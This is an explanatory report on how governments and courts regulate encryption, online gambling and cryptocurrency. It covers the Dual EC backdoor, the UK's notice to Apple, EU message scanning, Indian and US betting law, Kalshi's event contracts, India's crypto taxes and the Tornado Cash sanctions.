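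In September 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency had been working covertly to weaken encryption standards. NIST advised against using Dual EC that month and removed it in 2014. In 2015 Juniper Networks disclosed that intruders had tampered with its firewall software. Researchers found that the intruders had replaced a Dual EC constant with their own, which would have let them decrypt customers' traffic. Critics of Clipper had been able to examine and reject its arrangement for police access, but buyers of products that used Dual EC did not know it might also allow access to their data.

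### Use of encryption and the effect on the police

Strong encryption is now part of ordinary web browsing, banking and messaging. WhatsApp alone turned on end-to-end encryption for about a billion users in 2016. Criminals have come to use encryption, as the government warned, but later than officials expected. American courts have reported since 2001 whether encryption defeated a wiretap, but their annual *Wiretap Report* listed no such cases until 2012, when there were four. The number rose as phone apps began to encrypt messages by default. The reports probably understate the problem, since the police have little reason to seek a wiretap they expect to be useless.

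Other official figures have been too high. The FBI said that in 2017 it had been unable to open almost 7,800 phones and other devices, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once. The police also have sources of evidence that did not exist in the 1990s, such as location records and unencrypted backups in the cloud. Apple and the British government are now in a dispute over backups.

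### Britain's order to Apple

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, ministers can give a company a *technical capability notice*, a secret order to maintain the ability to help investigators. Apple normally holds the keys to customers' iCloud backups and can open them for the police. With an optional feature called Advanced Data Protection, the keys to most of the data are stored only on the customer's devices. Apple withdrew the feature from Britain in February 2025 after receiving a notice.

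The government refused to confirm that the notice existed, but the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed it on 19 November in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026). The tribunal rejected the argument that confirmation would damage national security, but it has not considered whether the notice is lawful. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that it will hear that question in the first half of 2027. The government says the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain help that it already gives the police. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), Apple questions whether the Act can be used to regulate the security features a company offers. The contents of the notice remain secret, but for British customers the result is a de facto ban on one form of encryption that is still available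 in most of the world.

Existing British users will have to turn the feature off, though Apple had not set a deadline when the tribunal ruled. People in Britain can still use other software to make encrypted backups that Apple has no key to, so the notice may affect ordinary customers more than determined criminals.

### The EU debate on scanning messages

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that could have made messaging services, including encrypted ones, scan for images of child sexual abuse. Critics call it "Chat Control". A service cannot scan an end-to-end encrypted message in transit, so it would have to check the message on the user's phone before encrypting it, a method called *client-side scanning*. This leaves the encryption intact, but the message is no longer private between sender and recipient.

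The EU's national governments dropped compulsory scanning from their position in November 2025. Firms such as Google and Meta can still scan unencrypted messages voluntarily, and in July 2026 the EU extended that permission until April 2028. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that end-to-end encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Signal remain exempt. The permanent law is still under negotiation. The European Parliament wants to limit scanning to suspects and require a judge's permission (Rudl, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, 2026), while the governments and the Commission want to make voluntary scanning permanent.

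*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that by late November the negotiators had provisionally left encrypted messages out, but a leak published on 1 December put that in doubt. According to Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, Ireland, which chairs the governments' talks, had proposed removing the explicit protection for end-to-end encryption from the voluntary scheme. The German Bar Association warned that this could lead to client-side scanning, and nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. But O'Keeffe (2026), in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*, reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk unless negotiators agreed "without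 delay". The negotiators were due to meet again on 8 December.

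## Online gambling: playing-hour limits, licences and event contracts

Courts in India and the United States have blocked bans on betting for different reasons. Judges ruled against the Indian state of Tamil Nadu because they decided that its power over gambling did not cover games of skill such as rummy. In the United States, courts rejected a law passed by Congress because it gave orders to state governments rather than to bookmakers. A judge also ruled against the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures markets, after concluding that an election is not a game. India has since brought its ban back in a stricter form, while Americans can now bet on sport by phone in most of the country.

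### Tamil Nadu's two bans

Since 1957 India's courts have distinguished between games of chance and games in which skill matters more. The constitution protects legitimate businesses but not gambling, and offering a game of skill counted as a legitimate business. Companies running online rummy, poker and fantasy sports relied on that distinction. The constitution also divides the subjects of legislation between the national parliament and the states, and Entry 34 on the states' list is "betting and gambling".

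In 2021, after reports of suicides among players in debt, Tamil Nadu amended its gaming law to prohibit online betting on rummy, poker or any other game. The Madras High Court, the state's highest court, struck down the ban on 3 August. Entry 34 of the Indian constitution's State List lets states legislate on "betting and gambling". The judges read this as "betting on gambling", so the state could prohibit bets on games of chance but not on games of skill. They also found the ban disproportionate because the state had not tried milder measures.

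The state's next law, passed in 2022, listed rummy and poker as games of chance. On 9 November 2023 the High Court removed the list and, as TaxGuru explains, read the Act's definitions as excluding both games. The court held that the state could not turn a game of skill into a game of chance by relabelling it. But it left most of the Act in force, including the power to make rules for games that the state could not ban.

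### Closing hours and identity checks

Tamil Nadu used that power in February 2025. Inc42's *Madras HC Upholds Tamil Nadu's Online Gaming Regulations* lists the main rules. Platforms had to close their money games from midnight to 5 a.m., keep out minors, and show players their spending limits and how much they had spent. After an hour of play, they had to show a warning every 30 minutes. Players had to prove their identity with Aadhaar, India's national identity number.

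The companies sued again, and the High Court ruled against them on 3 June 2025 in *Play Games 24x7 v State of Tamil Nadu* (2025). The companies complained that streaming services could stay open all night. According to Business Standard, the judges replied that nobody stakes money on a streaming service, and they denied that the rules were paternalistic. The law firm Fox Mandal reports that the judges accepted the Aadhaar check because it is harder to manipulate than other forms of identification. The court also rejected the companies' argument that the state was trespassing on national internet law, which AZB & Partners (2025) identify as one of the three main issues in the case.

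Tamil Nadu won this time because it chose a milder rule. Legal platforms could still operate 19 hours a day, so the judges could weigh a limited cost to the companies against the harm to players without deciding whether rummy was gambling. It is unknown whether the closing hours reduced anyone's losses, and they applied for only about six months before the national parliament shut the legal industry down.

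### India's national ban

India's Parliament passed the Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act on 21 August 2025. The Act prohibits all online games of skill or chance played for money. It also bans advertising for them and bars banks from processing payments to them, a chokepoint rule. E-sports and social games without stakes remain legal. The Act came into force only on 1 May 2026, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to the Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act, 2025*, but Dream11 and other leading companies stopped their money games within days of the vote.

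On 27 May 2026 India's Supreme Court reversed the Madras rulings and upheld both of Tamil Nadu's bans, along with a similar one in Karnataka. SCC Online's *Betting on games of skill is gambling, not business* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The court defined a bet as a stake on an uncertain outcome, made in the hope of winning substantially more than the stake. Even an expert cannot be sure of winning the next hand of rummy, so playing it for money is betting despite the skill involved. The judges also cited a 1949 debate in the Constituent Assembly, where T.T. Krishnamachari said that the states could use the constitution's entry on betting and gambling to prohibit rummy for money.

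The Court held that betting falls outside lawful commerce, so the companies had no right to trade in it. It added that the states could rely on their power over public order, because online betting had caused addiction, debt and suicides on a scale that affected whole communities.

The historical argument is strong, since the assembly was discussing the very game in dispute. The argument about the right to trade is weaker. Kumar and Harsha N, two law professors, call it somewhat circular in Supreme Court Observer's *From Skill to Stakes*, because the companies had argued that their games were a legitimate business and the Court answered by classifying them as betting. They also find the new boundary unclear. The Court said a fixed entry fee for a skill tournament is not a stake, because the prize does not depend on the fees, but many contests fall between a chess tournament of that kind and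 a rummy site that pays winners from the players' money.

In October, Tupikova (2026) reported in *Supreme Court of India Dismisses Junglee Games Review Petitions* that the Court had dismissed the companies' requests to reconsider. A day after the May ruling, the Court had also upheld a 28% tax on the full amount staked in online games, including past stakes (IBFD, *Supreme Court Upholds Retrospective GST on Online Gaming and Gambling*). The government had already raised the rate to 40% in September 2025, a month after Parliament voted for the ban. India also taxes cryptocurrency heavily but has not banned it.

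The companies' defeat may undermine Parliament's ban. If power over betting belongs to the states, Parliament needs some other power to prohibit it nationally, and the two professors doubt that its powers over subjects such as communications are enough. On 5 August 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hold a final hearing on the challenges to the Act. If the Court strikes down the Act, Tamil Nadu and Karnataka will keep their bans, and Nagaland, Sikkim and Meghalaya could resume licensing games of skill.

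### Murphy v. NCAA and the anticommandeering rule

In 1992 the US Congress passed the Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act, which prohibited states from authorising sports betting but did not make betting a federal crime. Nevada and three other states could keep the betting they already had. New Jersey legalised sports betting at its casinos and racetracks in 2012, and the sports leagues stopped it in court. In 2014 the state tried repealing its prohibition for those venues instead. The leagues sued again, and the lower courts held that a selective repeal was still an authorisation.

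The Supreme Court sided with New Jersey in *Murphy v. NCAA* on 14 May 2018. Justice Alito's majority opinion applied the *anticommandeering rule*, under which Congress may regulate private people and companies but may not order states to pass laws or refrain from passing them. The Court had used the rule in 1992 against a law that pushed states to legislate on radioactive waste, and in 1997 against one that made local police run background checks on gun buyers. The leagues argued that those laws ordered states to act, while the betting law only barred them from acting. Alito called this distinction "empty" because in both cases Congress dictates what a state legislature may do.

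Alito also gave a practical reason for the rule, which was that voters cannot easily tell whom to blame if Congress forces a state to keep an unpopular prohibition. The leagues' other defence was that the Act was ordinary preemption. Alito answered that federal law displaces state law only when it gives rights to private actors or restricts them, and this provision addressed only the states.

A separate part of the Act barred private companies from running sports betting under state law. Congress clearly had the power to do that, but six justices struck it down too because they thought Congress would not have wanted it to stand alone. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, would have kept it, which would have preserved much of the ban.

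### State licensing

By the end of 2025, 39 states and Washington, D.C. had legalised sports betting, about 30 of them online. A typical state law requires operators to hold a licence, check customers' ages and use location software to confirm they are in the state. Most states set the minimum age at 21 and let people add themselves to a list of customers whom operators must refuse. Some states have further restrictions. Massachusetts, for example, prohibits bets with credit cards.

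Nevada taxes sportsbooks at 6.75% of what they keep after paying winners, and New York taxes online operators at 51%. States therefore have a financial interest in the business they regulate. Americans placed about $4.9 billion in legal sports bets in 2017, nearly all in Nevada. In 2024 they placed almost $150 billion, according to the American Gaming Association, which represents casinos.

### Debt and bankruptcy after legalisation

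States legalised at different times, which lets researchers use a method called *difference-in-differences*:

effect = (change in states that legalised) − (change in states that had not)

The subtraction removes anything that affected all states alike, such as a national recession. It works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

Brett Hollenbeck, Poet Larsen and Davide Proserpio applied the method to a large national sample of credit records in *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* (2024). Average credit scores fell by about 0.3% (roughly two points on a score of 700) in states that legalised betting in any form, and by about 1% where people could bet online. In the states with online betting, the likelihood of bankruptcy rose by 25% to 30%, and lenders sent about 8% more debt to collection agencies. The damage was greatest among young men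 in poorer counties.

The increase in bankruptcies is small in absolute terms because few people go bankrupt in any year. Americans filed about 374,000 personal bankruptcies in 2022, or 14 for every 10,000 adults, so a rise of that size would add about four per 10,000. But most adults do not bet on sport, so the increase among those who do must be much higher.

Pandemic aid and pauses on debt collection cut personal bankruptcies by about half nationally between 2019 and 2022, when many states were legalising betting. If that support lasted longer in some states than in others, some of the apparent effect of betting in the comparison could come from the support ending.

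Scott Baker and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Gambling Away Stability* (2024), which also used a staggered comparison between states and followed the bank and card transactions of more than 200,000 households. For every dollar that households bet, they put about two dollars less into investment accounts. Because the drop is larger than the bet itself, either betting changed other spending as well or the estimate is imprecise. Households already short of money ran up more credit card debt and overdrew their accounts more often.

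Together, the two studies are good evidence that online betting has pushed some people into serious debt. They do not show how much any particular licence condition helps, because they compare legal betting with no legal betting, and most states adopted their safeguards on the day they legalised betting.

### Kalshi's election contracts

An *event contract* pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if something happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 60 cents therefore implies roughly a 60% chance. Federal law treats such contracts as financial products, which companies may offer on an exchange registered with the CFTC. In 2010 Congress allowed the agency to prohibit event contracts it finds contrary to the public interest, but only if they involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, activity illegal under federal or state law, or something similar.

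Kalshi, a registered exchange in New York, proposed contracts in 2023 on which party would control each house of Congress. The CFTC prohibited them that September, reasoning that staking money on a contest is gaming and that many states outlaw betting on elections. In September 2024 Judge Jia Cobb of the federal district court in Washington ruled for Kalshi. She held that the gaming or illegal activity must be the event behind the contract, not the act of buying it, and that elections are neither games nor illegal. She noted that the CFTC's reading could make any event contract count as illegal activity, since many states define gambling as staking money on an uncertain event.

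Cobb did not have to defer to the agency's definition of gaming, because the Supreme Court had ended *Chevron* deference ten weeks earlier. On 2 October an appeals court refused to suspend her ruling because the CFTC had not shown that the contracts would cause irreparable harm, and Kalshi opened trading a month before the presidential election. The CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025, under a new administration. In early 2026 it also withdrew a rule it had proposed in 2024, which would have defined gaming to include elections and sport.

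### The states and sports contracts

Kalshi began offering contracts on sports results in January 2025, although its lawyers had argued in the election case, which it won, that Congress wrote the gaming category for contracts on events such as the Super Bowl. The CFTC could have prohibited sports contracts under Judge Cobb's definition of gaming, but it let them trade. Michigan Public's *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future* (2026) reports that sport now typically makes up 80% or more of weekly trading on prediction markets.

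States objected that Kalshi was running a sportsbook without a licence, and several ordered it to stop. Kalshi sued them, arguing that federal law gives the CFTC exclusive authority. *Murphy* does not help the states, because if federal law gives exchanges a right to offer these contracts, it regulates private companies, which is the kind of preemption that Alito said Congress may use.

The main dispute is over the meaning of "swap", a class of financial contract that the CFTC oversees. The legal definition includes contracts that pay out depending on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". In April 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, ruled 2–1 for Kalshi. It held that sports contracts are swaps and that federal law probably preempts state gambling law for them (Legal Sports Report, *New Jersey Asks Supreme Court To Rule On Kalshi,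 Sports Predictions*).

On 28 August the Ninth Circuit unanimously reached the opposite result in Nevada's case. According to the law firm Proskauer, the court found Kalshi unlikely to prove that its sports contracts are swaps. Manatt's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Casts Uncertainty Over Prediction Markets for Sports Event Contracts* reports that the judges criticised the Third Circuit's reading as "literalist" and pointed to Congress's statement that states should have primary responsibility for deciding what gambling to allow.

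The Ninth Circuit has the better argument. Almost any football match has some commercial consequence, so a literal reading would make an ordinary bet with a sportsbook a swap too. Federal law bars ordinary customers from trading swaps outside a registered exchange, and the state licensing systems built since *Murphy* would then be illegal. Congress is unlikely to have done this in a 2010 banking law without mentioning it. Still, both rulings concern preliminary injunctions, so neither is a final decision.

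Other courts have also split. By May, Law360 (2026) had reported that the Sixth Circuit had let Ohio enforce its betting laws against Kalshi, while a federal judge had blocked Arizona from policing prediction markets. Kalshi has also appealed its losses in New York and Connecticut, according to Fortune (2026).

On 2 September, New Jersey asked the Supreme Court to take its case. Ohio, 38 other states and the District of Columbia supported the request (Tupikova, 2026, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*). The docket (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026, *No. 26-299*) also lists briefs from 145 Indian tribes, many of which depend on casino income, and from Gary Gensler, a former chairman of the CFTC. It includes a request to move the deadline for a response to 7 December. A law professor told InGame that the Court could turn New Jersey down and still accept a similar dispute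 later.

The CFTC has backed the exchanges in court and written its own rules for them. On 23 November it approved a rule on reporting trading data. From 29 January 2027 exchanges must also collect data on traders' identities, according to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026). On 3 December it proposed limits on advertising to ordinary customers.

A day later the CFTC approved a final rule, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). The old regulation flatly prohibited contracts involving gaming or the other listed activities. The new rule replaces that ban with a two-step public-interest test, according to Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026). CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets*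 (2026) reports that the rule takes effect 60 days after publication.

The new gaming rule could matter in the Supreme Court. DeFi Rate's *New Jersey Asks Supreme Court to Decide Whether Prediction Markets Are Sportsbooks* notes that the Ninth Circuit counted the old rule against Kalshi. That argument will soon be out of date, though the new rule cannot change what Congress meant by "swap".

### Powers left unused

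Of the three regulators, Congress kept the most power. After *Murphy*, it could have banned sports betting again with a law that applied to bookmakers, or set national safeguards. The SAFE Bet Act, a 2024 bill, would have limited advertising and the number of deposits a customer could make in a day, but it did not pass. The CFTC lost its power over election contracts but could have pursued its appeal, finished its 2024 rule or blocked sports contracts. Tamil Nadu was in the weakest position, because the ruling against it was based on the constitution and a new state law could not override it. It still wrote the most detailed rules for players and pursued its appeal, which it eventually won. The American regulators therefore retreated more because of politics than because of the courts.

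Displacement, where players move to unauthorised sites, is a problem under both strict and lenient rules. Telangana Today's *Supreme Court to hear challenges against Online Gaming Act* (2026) reports that a campaign group gave India's Supreme Court a list of 2,000 apps that the group said still offered betting despite the national ban. In 蕃新聞's *印度加強線上遊戲審查 禁實體貨幣遊戲並鎖定AI與加密貨幣* (2026), gambling consultant John Calderon said that offshore sites reach Indian players through messaging apps and virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. Vatsa's *Will VPNs Be Banned In India?* (2026) reports that the government has ordered VPN providers to help block gambling sites. Neither the list nor Calderon's account shows how many former rummy players have moved.

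Legal betting has not eliminated illegal betting in the United States either. The American Gaming Association estimated in 2022 that Americans bet about $64 billion a year on sport with illegal bookmakers and offshore sites. Its members compete with these operators, so it has reason to choose a high figure. Baker and colleagues found that legal betting did not replace other gambling, but cash or cryptocurrency sent to an offshore site is hard to identify in bank records.

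Some bettors also avoid state rules by using sellers inside the country. The prediction market Kalshi accepts customers from age 18 and has offered sports contracts in states that never legalised betting, including California and Texas. FanDuel and DraftKings, the two largest sportsbooks, opened their own prediction markets in December 2025 to reach customers in such states.

The CFTC's fight against election contracts also left some election betting offshore. By the time Kalshi's contracts opened in October 2024, traders had put more than $1 billion into the presidential race on Polymarket, an offshore exchange that had agreed in 2022 to exclude Americans. In November 2024 the FBI searched the home of its chief executive as part of an inquiry into whether Americans were still trading there. Prosecutors ended the inquiry without charges in July 2025, and Polymarket bought a CFTC-licensed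 exchange to return to the American market legally.

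## Cryptocurrency: banking bans, taxes and sanctions on code

A cryptocurrency such as bitcoin is a digital token that people can send to each other without a bank. A network of computers records every transfer on a shared public ledger called a *blockchain*. No company runs the network, so regulators usually act on the businesses around it. India's central bank ordered banks to cut off crypto exchanges, but the Supreme Court struck down the order in 2020. The government later taxed crypto heavily instead. In the United States, the Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program that makes payments hard to trace. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction code that nobody controls.

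### The Reserve Bank's circular

On 6 April 2018, the Reserve Bank of India issued *Prohibition on dealing in Virtual Currencies (VCs)*, which barred banks and payment companies from dealing in cryptocurrency or serving anyone who did. The ban covered accounts, loans and any transfer of money to buy or sell tokens, and gave companies three months to end existing relationships. The Reserve Bank had no power to prohibit owning or trading crypto, so both remained legal, and the rule instead restricted traders' access to banking.

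At the time, three exchanges alone had about 1.7 million verified users and handled about Rs 50 billion a month. After the circular, some exchanges switched to *peer-to-peer trading*, in which the exchange matched a buyer with a seller and held the tokens while the buyer paid the seller directly by bank transfer. Banks still carried the money, but each payment now looked like one person paying another.

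An industry association and several exchanges sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Internet and Mobile Association of India v. Reserve Bank of India* (2020). The exchanges argued that the Reserve Bank lacked the authority to issue the circular, and lost on that point. The judges held that the bank had very wide powers, including the power to act before any harm occurred, and that courts should defer to its decisions.

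The exchanges also relied on the constitutional right to carry on a trade or business, as India's online rummy companies did in their own cases. The Court first found that people who bought crypto as a hobby could not claim this right, because they had no trade to protect. Professional traders could still swap one token for another, or spend tokens wherever a seller accepted them. Only the exchanges had suffered a "deadly blow", because they could not operate without bank accounts.

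A restriction on the right to trade must pass a *proportionality test*, which has four parts:

1. The restriction must have a proper purpose.
2. It must be rationally connected to that purpose.
3. No less invasive measure must be available.
4. The importance of the purpose must justify the damage to the right.

The Reserve Bank had not considered milder measures before it issued the circular. In August 2019 the Court ordered it to respond to the exchanges' proposals, which included identity checks, minimum capital and insurance. The Reserve Bank rejected each one, and the judges chose not to examine its answers in detail.

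On 4 March 2020 the Court set the circular aside, mainly because the Reserve Bank had not found, in five years or more, that the exchanges had damaged any institution it regulated. The judges wanted to see "at least some semblance of any damage". They also noted that the Reserve Bank itself insisted that crypto was not banned. A government committee had proposed a bill to regulate exchanges and then, within a year, a bill to ban cryptocurrency altogether.

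The Court's reasoning is awkward, because a regulator with the power to act before harm occurs should not have to prove that it has occurred. The Court could more sensibly have asked for evidence that harm was likely. The Reserve Bank might have failed that test too, because one of its main examples, GainBitcoin, was a Rs 20 billion fraud that had cheated investors rather than banks.

The ruling left the Reserve Bank free to collect better evidence and try again, but the bank did not issue another circular. Some banks kept citing the old one when they warned customers against crypto, and in May 2021 the Reserve Bank had to tell them that it was no longer valid. Less visible pressure also continued. In April 2022 the American exchange Coinbase opened in India, taking deposits through the country's main instant-payment system, but stopped taking them within days. Its chief executive blamed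 "informal pressure" from the Reserve Bank. Such pressure is hard for a company to challenge in court because there is no order to strike down.

### Taxes, registration and blocked websites

The bill to ban crypto never reached a vote. On 1 February 2022 the government announced two taxes instead, and the finance minister told Parliament that taxing crypto did not settle whether it would remain legal. The government could also impose a tax without showing that exchanges had harmed banks, which the Reserve Bank had failed to show.

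The first tax, in force from April 2022, takes 30% of any gain, regardless of the seller's income or how long they held the token. A 4% surcharge on the tax brings the rate to 31.2%. Losses on one token do not reduce the tax on gains from another. Someone who makes Rs 50,000 on bitcoin and loses Rs 50,000 on ether still owes Rs 15,600.

From July 2022, buyers also had to deduct 1% of the price of each sale and pay it to the government, although Indian exchanges usually do this for trades on their platforms. Trades totalling up to Rs 10,000 or Rs 50,000 a year are exempt, depending on the buyer. The deduction is an advance payment of the seller's income tax. It also leaves a record of each sale, which was part of its purpose.

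In March 2023 the government extended the money-laundering law to crypto businesses. They must register with the Financial Intelligence Unit, a government agency that collects reports of suspicious payments, and must check customers' identities. These rules also cover foreign exchanges with Indian customers. In December 2023 the Unit sent notices to nine of them, including Binance, the world's largest, and asked for their websites to be blocked. The block took effect on 12 January 2024.

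### What a 1% deduction does to a frequent trader

A 1% deduction barely matters to someone who buys bitcoin and sells it five years later. But it applies to the whole sale price rather than the profit, and the Income Tax Department's *TDS on payment for the transfer of virtual digital assets* confirms that a day trader pays it each time a trade closes. If a trader reinvests everything after each sale and prices do not change:

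cash left = starting cash × (1 − r)ⁿ

Here r is the rate of deduction and n is the number of sales. The table shows what remains of Rs 100,000.

| Number of sales | 1% deduction | 0.1% deduction | 0.01% deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Rs 90,438 | Rs 99,004 | Rs 99,900 |
| 100 | Rs 36,603 | Rs 90,479 | Rs 99,005 |
| 200 | Rs 13,398 | Rs 81,865 | Rs 98,020 |

A 1% deduction from each sale takes half of a trader's money after 69 sales. Traders can claim back anything collected beyond the income tax they owe, but Gautam and Sharma (2024) estimate in *Taxes And Takedowns* that a deduction made in the first month of the tax year is refunded almost 18 months later.

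The rule is hardest on *market makers*, firms that constantly offer to buy and sell a token and earn the small gap between the two prices. To keep its cash from shrinking, a market maker would have to sell each token for at least 1.01% more than it paid, but on a busy exchange the gap is usually far smaller. When market makers leave, ordinary customers get worse prices, which gives them another reason to leave.

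Gautam and Sharma call the deduction a close analogue of India's tax on share sales, which is 0.1% or less. The comparison is only partly fair, because the share tax is a final cost, whereas the crypto deduction counts towards the seller's income tax. For a frequent trader, though, the delay in getting that credit alone makes trading on an Indian exchange impractical.

### How much trading moved abroad

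Most of the estimates come from the Esya Centre, a technology policy think tank in New Delhi. The acknowledgements in its reports do not name a funder, but they show close ties to the crypto industry. Its first study (Esya Centre, 2022) had "knowledge support" from Taxsutra, a tax information service. Later reports thank the Bharat Web3 Association, the industry's trade body, for data and help with a survey of exchange executives. The Esya Centre recommends a lower tax, which the exchanges also want.

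The first study estimated that about $3.85 billion of trading moved from Indian to foreign exchanges between February and October 2022, according to Forkast. The next, *Impact Assessment of Tax Deducted at Source* (Gautam, 2023), estimated that Indians traded Rs 3.5 trillion, about $40 billion, on foreign platforms between July 2022 and early October 2023, which would be more than 90% of all their crypto trading.

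The $40 billion comes from a single daily figure, $52 million of trading by Indians on Binance. Gautam scaled it up using Binance's share of Indian web traffic to foreign exchanges, then multiplied by 458 days. The study's rupee data from foreign exchanges begin only in May 2023, so the estimate assumes that trading was just as heavy the year before. It also converts dollars at Rs 88, though the rupee never fell that low in the period, which inflates the rupee total by at least 5%.

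Gautam concluded that the government had missed about Rs 35 billion in deductions, nearly 14 times what it had collected. This estimate assumes that Indians would have traded just as much at home while paying the 1%. But Gautam's main argument is that the 1% stops people from trading, so the true loss must be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

The study also estimated that 3 to 5 million users had moved to foreign platforms. To test cause and effect, it compares Indians' use of Indian exchanges with their use of foreign ones. But the tax was also sending customers to the foreign exchanges, so the comparison counts each move twice. If 100 people switch, Indian exchanges lose 100 users and foreign ones gain 100, which shows up as a gap of 200. The tax was also not the only change in 2022, when crypto prices crashed worldwide and exchanges lost access to instant payments in the same month that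 the 30% tax began.

A study from NALSAR, a law university in Hyderabad, found that trading on Indian exchanges fell by about 97% between February 2022 and January 2024 and active users fell by 81%, according to KoinX's *2026 India Crypto Offshore Trading Statistics*. Bitcoin's price was about the same at both dates, so the price crash between them cannot alone explain the drop.

Official figures also suggest that Indian exchanges have lost ground. Crypto sales declared to the government came to Rs 512 billion in the year to March 2025, or about Rs 43 billion a month nationwide, according to figures that the Finance Ministry gave to Parliament in December 2025 and KoinX's *India 1% TDS on Crypto Statistics for 2026* reports. Three exchanges alone had reported more than that in 2018. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but the Indian market has clearly missed most of the growth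 since. Declared sales rose 41% in the latest year, while worldwide trading, according to *Taxation of Digital Assets in India* (2025), roughly quadrupled between 2023 and late 2024.

Gautam and Sharma found that peer-to-peer trading fell by about 5% after the block on the nine foreign websites, then rose to almost five times its earlier level. Users could get around the block with a VPN. But bitcoin's price also rose from about $43,000 to more than $73,000 in the two months after the block, so excitement about rising prices may explain much of the increase in trading. Gautam and Sharma estimate that Indians held $13.4 billion of crypto on exchanges, only 9% of it on Indian platforms that followed the rules.

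### Tax collected and the position in 2026

Judging by declared sales, the 1% deduction raised about Rs 2.2 billion in the nine months to March 2023, Rs 3.6 billion the next year and Rs 5.1 billion, about $60 million, the year after. The 30% tax on gains raised another Rs 2.7 billion and Rs 4.4 billion in the first two of those years. These sums are small for the Indian government, but revenue was never the main aim.

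The industry's estimates of uncollected tax have kept growing. The Esya Centre raised its figure to Rs 60 billion in December 2024, ThePrint reported. A year later, a report backed by CoinDCX, one of India's largest exchanges, put the amount at Rs 110 billion, according to *Indian Crypto Tax Rules Push 90% Trading Offshore, Costing Government Billions* (Singh, 2025).

Gautam and Sharma argue that a deduction of 0.01% would bring in 32 times as much revenue over 18 months as the present 1%. This is their weakest claim, because it comes from simulating one typical market maker with starting values supplied by Indian exchanges. Their case for a lower rate does not depend on it. If the purpose of the deduction is to record who is trading, a much smaller one would record the same sales and give traders less reason to leave.

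Registration has worked better than blocking alone. KuCoin and Binance, two of the nine blocked exchanges, registered in 2024 and paid fines, and the government restored access to both. The Financial Intelligence Unit counted 49 registered exchanges in 2024–25, four of them foreign. In October 2025 it sent notices to 25 more foreign platforms. Blocking a website gives an exchange that wants Indian customers a reason to register, even when many of those customers can get around the block.

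India's February 2026 budget left both tax rates unchanged and added penalties for businesses that fail to report crypto transactions. The country still has no general law on cryptocurrency. Parliament has also not passed a law cutting crypto exchanges off from banks, like the one it passed for online money games in 2025.

### How Tornado Cash works

Ethereum is a blockchain whose currency is called ether. Anyone can look up every transfer on it. Accounts appear as strings of characters instead of names, but someone who connects an account to a person can trace that person's other payments too.

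Tornado Cash hides the link between the account that deposits cryptocurrency and the account that withdraws it. A user sends a fixed amount, such as 1 ether, to a shared pool and gets a secret password, then later uses the password to withdraw 1 ether to a new account with no history. If 1,000 people have each deposited 1 ether, an observer has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing whose deposit a withdrawal came from, but if only one person has used the pool, the link is obvious.

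The new account needs ether to pay the network's transaction fee, but sending it from an old account would reveal the connection between the two. Third parties called *relayers* solve this by paying the fee and keeping part of the withdrawal.

The pools are *smart contracts*, programs stored on the blockchain that run automatically when someone sends them a transaction. The developers could change the pools until 2020, when they gave up that power in a procedure involving more than 1,100 volunteers. Since then, nobody has been able to alter or delete the pools.

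Some users had ordinary reasons for wanting privacy. One used Tornado Cash to give money to Ukraine without exposing himself to Russian hackers, and another began using it after a stranger linked his crypto to his home address. But the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking group that had stolen nearly $1 billion in cryptocurrency, also used it to launder money. On 8 August 2022 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs American sanctions, blacklisted Tornado Cash and prohibited Americans from dealing with it. OFAC did not claim that North Korea owned or controlled the software.

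### Use before and after the sanctions

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measured the effect using public blockchain records from 2020 to 2023.

| Weekly average | Before the sanctions | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 |
| New accounts making deposits | 297 | 70 |

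Total Tornado Cash transactions fell by 72%. The researchers had no similar, unsanctioned service to compare, but the drop came immediately after the sanctions were announced, and they found no sign that the market expected them. The code still worked, but most people had reached it through the main website, which went offline. Some large exchanges also began refusing transfers connected to Tornado Cash.

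The average amount held in the pools for 0.1, 1 and 10 ether was higher after the sanctions than before, and only the pool for 100 ether held less. Pools that hold more money offer more privacy, so the service remained useful for small sums. The sanctions did the most damage to the 100-ether pool, which was the best suited to laundering large amounts, but the data cannot show whether the users who left were launderers.

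The study also covers the firms that process Ethereum transactions. A transaction takes effect only when it enters a *block*, a batch of transactions that the network adds to the ledger. A few firms called builders assemble most blocks. In August 2023 a federal judge in Texas upheld the sanctions. By the end of that month, builders responsible for 89% of blocks had stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. From then until December, one builder, Titan, handled nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that the large builders processed.

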